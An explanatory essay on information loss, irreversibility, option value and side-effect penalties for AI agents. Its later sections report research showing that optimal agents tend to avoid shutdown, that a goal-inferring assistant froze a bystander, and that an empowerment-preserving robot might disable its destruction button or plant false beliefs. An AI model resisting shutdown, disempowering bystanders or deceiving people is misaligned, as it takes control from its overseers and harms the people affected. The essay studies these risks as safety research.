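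Van Rooyen tested the model on a computer that solved about 1,354 sets of equations a second, with α set to 0.5. In eight runs, the outside load rose slowly until the system collapsed, at between 69% and 80% of capacity. After adjustment for the measured solving times, the model's limit was 80%. The system recovered only when the load fell to about 16% of capacity, far below the 50% in the simple calculation, because a backlog of up to 18,000 tasks had built up.

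This is good evidence that such systems can collapse suddenly and recover late. But the test program created the extra tasks by design, so the result doesn't show how often real AI systems generate work in this way. The experiment also didn't measure what a reset restores. That part of the claim is close to true by definition, because the third kind of state has no compact record. Even if operators haven't saved the state itself, they can rebuild the backlog by running the system again if it is deterministic and they have kept its starting point and every later input.

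A backup can look complete when it isn't. *MMLA* (2026) gives the example of a rollback that restores a model's weights but not the running averages that its training algorithm uses. The weights match the saved version, but the next training update changes them differently than it would have with the averages restored. In *MIGRO* (2026), a memory system for language models, restoring an archive returns rounded numbers, not the more precise originals. If a system rounds to one decimal place and saves 0.7, the original could have been anywhere between 0.65 and 0.75.

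### Information that survives out of reach

In fundamental physics, information about the past may never be lost. Under classical mechanics, two different exact states of an isolated system never develop into the same state, and quantum mechanics has a similar rule. So if someone burns a letter, the exact state of the smoke, ash and light still determines, in principle, what was written in it.

Less exact descriptions lose information even when the underlying laws are reversible. *Reversible Simulations of Elastic Collisions* (2013) is about simulated particles that bounce off one another without losing energy. To run such a simulation backwards, a program must determine which of two arrangements preceded each impact. Unless programmers redesign the procedure, this takes one extra bit of memory per impact.

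Information can also be present but useless to anyone who can't read enough of it. Suppose a computer hides one bit in a hundred memory cells. It fills 99 of them at random, then sets the last so that the total number of ones is even if the hidden bit is 0 and odd if it is 1. Someone who reads all hundred cells can recover the bit, but reading only 99 reveals nothing about it. Wu defines a measure of the information available within a limited number of reads, and uses the data-processing inequality to show that this measure can't exceed the information stored. The measure also can't exceed one bit per cell read.

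The burned letter is like the hidden bit, but with vastly more cells, some of them traveling away from Earth at the speed of light. The text may still be physically preserved, but recovering it is prohibitively difficult, which is what people usually mean when they call information lost. The difficulty is in collecting the traces, not in supplying the energy to handle the information. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit at room temperature must release at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat, and van Rooyen notes that a modern AI chip uses more than a hundred million times as much for a single operation.

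### Knowledge that people can find again

The collision proof doesn't apply when the restorer has another source for the lost information, and the world is such a source for much of science and mathematics. If every mathematics book disappeared, people could still count pebbles. Panigrahy (2010), in *Can Knowledge be preserved in the long run?*, expects a society that lost basic arithmetic to rediscover it quickly, but thinks that group theory, the mathematics of symmetry, might take a long time. Nobody could rediscover the words of a lost play this way, because nothing else in the world depends on them closely enough to reveal them. The proof therefore limits recovery most for historical particulars, such as who said what, and least for general laws.

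Panigrahy asks whether people can keep knowledge for thousands of years, and counts it as knowledge only if they can use it. Error-correcting codes can protect stored bits for an extremely long time if someone keeps repairing the errors. But a reader also needs the program that interprets the bits, a machine to run it, a manual for the machine, and someone who understands the manual's language. A misshelved library book is almost as hard to use as a lost one. People can also forget how to make something after they stop making it, as happened with Greek fire, an ancient incendiary weapon.

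Storage and attention are limited as well. Suppose a society can maintain a million works and produces 10,000 new ones a year. It can keep everything for a century, but after a thousand years it can keep only a tenth of what it has produced. Summaries and better theories help, because one concise result can replace many older ones. But they also discard details, and people may not notice the loss of a detail they later need. Panigrahy suggests that a society could steadily lose knowledge while believing that its knowledge was only growing.

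Panigrahy concludes that people can't reliably preserve knowledge forever. This is plausible for knowledge as a whole, but Panigrahy argues from examples and a comparison with entropy, which don't prove that any particular item must disappear. A text could last indefinitely if the risk of losing it fell fast enough, just as a regime could if its risk of losing power did.

### Species, languages and civilizations

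Extinct species, dead languages and collapsed civilizations are the standard examples of irreversible loss, but information limits their recovery to different degrees.

| Loss | Other records that may survive | What may have no other record | Obstacles besides information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species | DNA in remains, living relatives | Learned behavior, most individual variation | A surrogate mother or egg, a habitat |
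| Language | Texts, recordings, related languages | Unwritten stories, everyday usage | People who want to speak it |
| Civilization | Books, tools, survivors, the laws of nature | Details of its institutions and daily life | Climate, fuel, soil, population |

A dead language is the closest of the three to the number with missing digits. *Knowledge as Code* (2026), citing the scholar Walter Ong, notes that a society without writing keeps its knowledge only in living memory. Whatever people stop repeating soon vanishes, and stories change as people pass them on. When the last speaker of an unrecorded language dies, linguists may have only related languages to work from, which let them reconstruct some words and sounds. Even written texts can be unreadable. Scholars learned to read Egyptian hieroglyphs with the help of the Rosetta Stone, which has the same decree in Greek, but they still can't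 read Linear A, a script from ancient Crete.

After a species goes extinct, the information needed to revive it may survive. Preserved tissue can contain its DNA, and living relatives share most of that DNA. But a single genome lacks the genetic variation of a population, and DNA doesn't record a migration route that young birds learn from older ones. Whether the revived animals would count as the same species depends on what people want back, as Wu's g does. Even with a perfect genome, revival would require an egg, a mother to carry the embryo, and somewhere for the animals to live.

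Civilizational collapse is the case where recovery requires restoring the least of the past. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), recovery requires only enough capacity for a viable human future, not a return to today's institutions or technologies, and a collapse is irreversible if that capacity is permanently gone. Many different pasts could support the same recovery, so it doesn't depend on most of the information that distinguishes them. Losing that information would still matter to historians, or to anyone who valued a particular culture for its own sake.

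In a draft written in 2019 and 2020, the researcher Luisa Rodriguez estimated how long recovery might take after a catastrophe that forced survivors back to hunting and gathering. Farming began independently in several places once the climate had stabilized after the last ice age, so she expects people to develop it again. Industrialization is harder to judge because it has happened only once. Some historians think ancient Rome or Song-dynasty China came close, while others think Britain had a rare combination of coal, high wages and a culture of invention. Rodriguez's central guess is that suitable conditions arise about once in 10,000 years, with a 90% range of 500 to 30,000 years. On a pessimistic view, the average is 90,000 years.

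She expects surviving books, machines and skills to make recovery 3 to 90 times faster, which gives a best guess of 100 to 3,700 years and a pessimistic range of 1,000 to 33,000 years. Her rough upper bound is 250,000 years if survivors lost the critical knowledge and skills. She estimates the natural risk of human extinction at 1 in 870,000 per year, and the table applies that rate to her recovery times.

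| Time to recover | Chance of natural extinction first |
|---|---|
| 100 years | 0.01% |
| 3,700 years | 0.4% |
| 33,000 years | 3.7% |
| 250,000 years | 25% |

Rodriguez puts the chance of recovery between 97% and 99.99%, though it is slightly lower in the 33,000-year case. The last two rows suggest that what survives a collapse can matter a great deal, but the difference reflects surviving goods as well as knowledge. A surviving engine, for example, can be both used as a machine and studied to learn how to build another.

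The estimates are fragile. They extrapolate from a single industrial revolution, and the extinction rate leaves out wars, engineered diseases and other human-made dangers. They also assume that survivors will eventually recover unless they go extinct first. Rodriguez has since become more pessimistic, mainly because extreme climate change could make farming much harder for hundreds of thousands of years.

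Knowledge can replace some missing resources. Drawing on work by Lewis Dartnell, Rodriguez describes how survivors could fertilize crops with nitrogen from manure, potassium from wood ash and phosphorus from crushed bones. With seeds, crop rotation and better tools, one farm worker could eventually feed five other people. But survivors who knew how to build a steam engine would still need coal, and people have already burned much of the coal that was easiest to reach. Each further collapse could leave less of it. If the chances of rebuilding after three successive collapses were 90%, 70% and 40%, a civilization would have about a 25% chance of recovering from all three, even if it lost no knowledge.

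### Information as a basis for ethics

*An Informational Preservation Framework for Decision Making under Radical Uncertainty* bases ethics on preservation. Nobody can fully know the future value of a species, a culture or an idea, and destroying one permanently removes possibilities. The framework therefore rests on a single axiom, presented as unprovable, that preserving possibilities "weakly dominates" eliminating them when the value of possible futures is radically uncertain, meaning that it is at least as good in every case and better in some. The framework treats well-being, dignity and other traditional values as pursuits of particular kinds of future, all of which depend on keeping possibilities open.

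The advice is sensible when keeping something costs little and nobody could recreate it. For example, recording the last speakers of a language is cheap compared with what a later generation might pay for the recordings. This is the reasoning behind quasi-option value.

As a general rule, though, the axiom is too strong. Throwing a record away is reasonable if keeping it costs more than its expected value. Someone who thinks the uncertainty is too deep for probabilities can't make this comparison, but then the case for preservation requires it to be at least as good as disposal in *every* case, which is false if it has any cost. It is also false for dangerous information. Keeping the recipe for a deadly virus preserves one possibility, but someone could use it to destroy many other possibilities, and storing a ruler's values perfectly could help lock them in. When space is limited, preserving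 one thing can mean losing another, and the axiom doesn't indicate which to choose.

The framework also uses "information" to mean a system's capacity to generate distinct futures, whereas the collision proof is about telling different pasts apart. Someone who deletes an old diary may lose a record of their past without losing any future they care about. Having more possible futures also isn't necessarily better, since a bomb with a random trigger has more of them than a bomb that can't go off.

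The framework recommends deliberately delegating decisions to artificial general intelligence because human institutions coordinate badly on a global scale. On this view, objective measures of possibility would turn alignment into a tractable engineering problem. But somebody still has to decide which futures count as distinct and how much each one matters, just as somebody has to for the states in relative reachability.

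## A shared formula and where it fails

Advice to preserve possibilities is hard to apply without a way to count them. One way is to ask what people could still achieve under each of the goals that might turn out to be right. This gives a single formula for much of what the side-effect penalties and the economics of waiting have in common.

### The average of the best results

Suppose that nobody yet knows which goal is right, but that people will find out before they make their later choices. Let w(g) be the probability that goal g is right, and V(s; g) the best result they could still get from state s if it is. They can follow the best plan for whichever goal they discover, so the worth of a state is an average over goals:

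W(s) = Σ over goals g of w(g) × V(s; g)

The cost of an action that leads to state c instead of state b is the fall in this average:

cost = W(b) − W(c)

For example, if there is a 20% chance that someone will want to put flowers in a vase, and doing so would be worth 10, breaking the vase causes an expected loss of 2. An action is worth taking if its immediate gain exceeds the expected loss it causes.

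Used this way, the formula is a synthesis, not an established theorem, but its parts have precedents. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studies people who choose a set of options now and one item from it later. A diner unsure what they will want to eat may prefer a menu with fish and steak to a menu with only one of them. Kreps proves that, under certain conditions, such a person ranks menus as if they added up the value of each menu's best dish for every taste they might later have. The future-tasks bonus of Krakovna and colleagues has the same form, with tasks in place of tastes.

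*Metis AI* (2026) informally links quasi-option value to AI. It argues that systems built to maximize expected value will undervalue flexibility because they treat a decision as a one-shot calculation. This is true only if the calculation leaves out later choices. W is an expected value that includes them.

### Penalties and option value as special cases

To get relative reachability from the formula, let there be one goal for each state, worth 1 if the agent reaches that state, and give all goals equal weight. W is then the average reachability of all states. But relative reachability ignores gains before it averages, so

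relative reachability = cost + average gain in reachability

The two measures are equal when no state becomes easier to reach. This is always the case if reachability is undiscounted and the agent could certainly have got from the baseline to its current state. It could then have reached any state it can reach now by going through the current one. The row of vases meets this condition. Attainable utility also equals the cost if its auxiliary goals have equal weights and the agent doesn't become better able to achieve any of them, whether or not the penalty ignores gains.

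With discounting, the measures can disagree even about whether to penalise a walk across a room. In the four-state world with one vase, walking towards the intact vase makes one state slower to reach and three states quicker to reach, including two in which the vase is broken. At γ = 0.99, relative reachability gives the robot a penalty of 0.0025 for this walk, while the shared formula gives it a bonus of about 0.005.

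Letting gains cancel losses can also hide damage. Krakovna and colleagues discuss empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's actions control what happens next. If an agent replaced the sushi on a conveyor belt with a vase, its empowerment might not change, so a penalty on lost empowerment would miss the damage. W would miss it too if the goals that need sushi and those that need a vase counted equally. Offsetting losses with gains is fine if the weights are right, but a designer who is guessing at them may prefer to ignore gains.

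For quasi-option value, let N(s) be the best expected result from s if people learn nothing more and have to follow one plan whatever the right goal is. Learning then adds W(s) − N(s) to the worth of a state, and the cost splits into three parts:

W(b) − W(c) = [W(b) − N(b)] + [N(b) − N(c)] − [W(c) − N(c)]

If c leaves nothing to choose, learning is useless there and the last part is zero. The first part is the quasi-option value, so

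cost = quasi-option value + difference in value without learning

In the land example, the possible "goals" are the two second-period results. Leaving out the immediate gain of 2, undeveloped land is worth 5 with learning and 0 without it, while developed land is worth 0 either way. The cost of developing is therefore 5 + 0 = 5. If the bad result were −14 instead of −10, developed land would be worth −2 on average, and the cost would be 5 + 2 = 7.

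Economists already had this split. Traeger reports Mensink and Requate's result that the Dixit-Pindyck value equals the quasi-option value plus a "pure postponement value", the gain from delay without learning. For the land, the pure postponement value is 5 − 2 = 3, which is also the cost of 5 minus the immediate gain of 2.

The third part matters when an action leaves some choices open. If someone who owns two such plots with independent results develops only one, the value of learning falls from 10 to 5. The owner loses 5, although the quasi-option value of leaving both plots alone is 10.

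### Whose options count

Naiff and Goel call relative reachability and attainable utility "indexical" because both measure what the agent itself can still attain. If V measures the agent's own abilities, W is close to a formal definition of power. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines power as this average, after subtracting the reward for the present state (which the agent can no longer influence) and rescaling.

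Suppose an agent can settle permanently in any of ten states, one of which is shutdown, and each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. Shutdown is the best state in one case out of ten. Shutdown is worth 0.5 on average, while a free choice among all ten states is worth about 0.91. Turner and colleagues prove a more general result by swapping rewards between states. If a reward function makes shutdown best, swapping the rewards of shutdown and another state makes that other state best. So across all such rearrangements, most reward functions favor avoiding shutdown.

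The theorem covers optimal policies in finite MDPs, not trained systems. Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents that care about the distant future would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but say they don't yet formally understand when power-seeking disempowers other agents. Rewarding an agent for its own W would still be a mistake, because it would encourage the agent to disable its off switch, which decrease-only penalties only fail to discourage.

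Counting people's options instead raises the question of which people to count. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) put a user, a bystander and an assistant in small gridworlds with boxes that could block the way. They trained the assistant to help only the user, either by increasing the user's empowerment or by inferring the user's goal. They then measured the bystander's empowerment as the mutual information between the bystander's actions over three steps and the state that followed. The table shows how often, in 100 layouts per row, the bystander's empowerment was lower than with an assistant that acted at random.

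| What the assistant can do | Trained on the user's empowerment | Trained on the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistant's objective mattered most when the assistant had the most power. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise and froze the bystander to remove that noise. The other assistant had less reason to do this because it already modeled the bystander as moving at random.

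Reachability does not always reflect such losses. A bystander may still reach a place because somebody else happens to clear the path, even though the bystander's own actions now make less difference.

The rates depend on the baseline, though. In one layout, the bystander starts trapped in a corner and the trained assistant leaves the box where it is. A random assistant might free the bystander by accident, but one that did nothing would not, so an inaction baseline would show no harm.

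Yang and colleagues also trained an assistant on the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the user-only assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new assistant raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. It also earned the user significantly less reward. There is no obvious way to weight one person's empowerment against the other's.

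Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, address this problem with axioms about fairness. They measure a person's power in bits, so that someone who can be sure of getting whichever of two outcomes they want has 1 bit. They then combine people's power as

−log₂ of Σ over people h of 2^(−ξ × power of h)

where ξ sets how much inequality counts. With ξ = 2, no increase in the power of three other people who have 1 bit each can make up for taking away one person's last bit. A simple average of everyone's power would allow that trade if the others gained enough.

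Protecting human options doesn't guarantee that people can shut the AI down. In Heitzig and Potham's toy models, a robot with this objective usually lets people pause it but disables a button that would destroy it, because destroying it would permanently deprive people of its help. It might also give people false beliefs about one another if that helped them attain their goals. The paper derives these predictions from theory and doesn't test them on a trained system.

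### What people could do and what they will do

V is calculated as if people will follow the best possible policy. Suppose a regime has a one-in-a-million chance of reform each year. Its half-life is about 693,000 years, although its rulers could reform it tomorrow. Count each free year as 1 and each year under the regime as 0. Over a million years, the regime lowers the expected total by about 1 if its rulers follow the best policy and start reforming at once, but by about 632,000 if the chance of reform stays at one in a million each year. Greaves's objection to measuring humanity's potential by its best possible conduct applies here too.

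Replacing the best policy with a forecast of what people will do creates the opposite problem. A law that took the vote away from people who were never going to use it would then count as no loss.

Heitzig and Potham offer a compromise. They model how a person would behave if they had a given goal, including the mistakes they would make. Losing the right to vote therefore counts as a loss even for people who don't want to vote, because they would vote if they wanted to.

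This also means that having more options can reduce a person's power. In their model, a person becomes less likely to pick the intended item as the menu grows. Someone who gets what they want 53% of the time from 19 options has about 2.4 bits of power. With 100 options, the same person succeeds 17% of the time and has about 1.5 bits. With the best policy, they would always succeed, and the longer menu would give them more power.

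The compromise doesn't fully settle the case of the regime, because whether the regime looks permanent depends on whose behavior counts as a choice and whose counts as a fact about the world. A citizen who wants reform still has almost no chance of getting it, because the rulers' behavior is part of the citizen's circumstances. A ruler who wanted reform could have it. Humanity as a whole would get reform if it wanted it, because nobody else's behavior could stand in the way.

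Heitzig and Potham warn that training could also introduce "wishful thinking" into an AI's model of how people behave. For instance, an AI that overestimated how well people would manage without a hospital would conclude that closing it would do little harm.

### Which goals count, and how much

Suppose that draining a wetland loses 10 if later generations turn out to value wetlands and gains 2 if they turn out to value farmland. With w as the probability that they value wetlands,

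cost = 10w − 2 × (1 − w) = 12w − 2

The cost is positive only if w is above one in six, and the formula does not supply w.

The weights placed on different goals can reverse the usual result about shutdown. Turner and colleagues note that if all the weight is on a goal of being in the terminal state, that state has the greatest power. When they claim that most goals favor survival, they give each rearrangement of rewards equal weight. Developers don't choose goals at random, although they may mistakenly choose one that rewards survival.

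Goals also need a common scale, because only the product w(g) × V(s; g) affects W. Doubling the value of every result under one goal has the same effect as doubling that goal's weight. Heitzig and Potham avoid part of this problem by scoring every goal from 0 to 1, according to how surely and quickly the person would attain it. But then wanting a green fence counts as much as wanting to see one's children. Survival gets extra protection only indirectly, because a dead person can't pursue most goals.

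Even when people agree on the weights, they still have to decide whether to take a plain average. Suppose one person can be sure of getting whichever of two outcomes they want, and another has a 50% chance of getting whichever of four they want. Added up over the outcomes, each person's chances of success total 2. Heitzig and Potham prefer reliability, so they square the chances before adding them. The totals are then 2 for the first person and 1 for the second, which are 1 bit and 0 bits in base-2 logarithms.

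### If nobody learns which goal is right

If people have only a probability p of learning the right goal in time, the cost of an action that leaves no further choice becomes

cost = p × quasi-option value + difference in value without learning

For the original plot of land this is 5p, as before. The formula also has to allow for actions that change p. Suppose a government leaves the land untouched but bans the research that would reveal its value. Every later use of the land remains possible, but its worth falls from 5 to 0, the same loss as if the owner had developed it. A measure based only on the land's physical state would show no loss, so the state has to include what people know and can still find out.

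Learning also has to mean discovering what is right, not just acquiring new wishes. A regime that designed its citizens to want what it already provided would score well if the weights came from those citizens. Using the weights people had before the regime took over avoids this result, but then a real change of mind can't count as progress either, because the formula doesn't distinguish persuasion from manipulation.

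### Records and ways back

Losing information and losing a way back are different things, and either can happen without the other.

| | People can get back | People cannot get back |
|---|---|---|
| **Complete record** | A deleted file with a backup | A stranger who has read a private address, with a full log of the email |
| **No record** | A closed support ticket whose old status nobody noted | The untold stories of an unrecorded language's last speaker |

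A complete log of the email doesn't undo the disclosure. If a support ticket was equally likely to have been "open" or "on hold" and nobody noted which, the best guess is right half the time. If the correct status is worth 10 and the wrong one is worth 0, the missing note reduces the expected value by 5.

The shared formula gives this answer only if V covers plans people could follow with the records they have. If V is calculated as if they knew the old status, the formula gives zero. The collision proof shows a limit on what people can work out from a record, while irreversibility limits which states they can reach through their actions. Both can lower V, but a backup removes only the first limit.

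Good records can even make a change harder to reverse. Forethought describes a constitution enforced by AI. If each new version of the AI had an independent 1% chance of a lasting change in its values, and nobody corrected it, the original values would have a 37% chance of surviving 100 versions. Perfect copying and correction would raise that chance to 100%, so preserving information would make the regime last longer.
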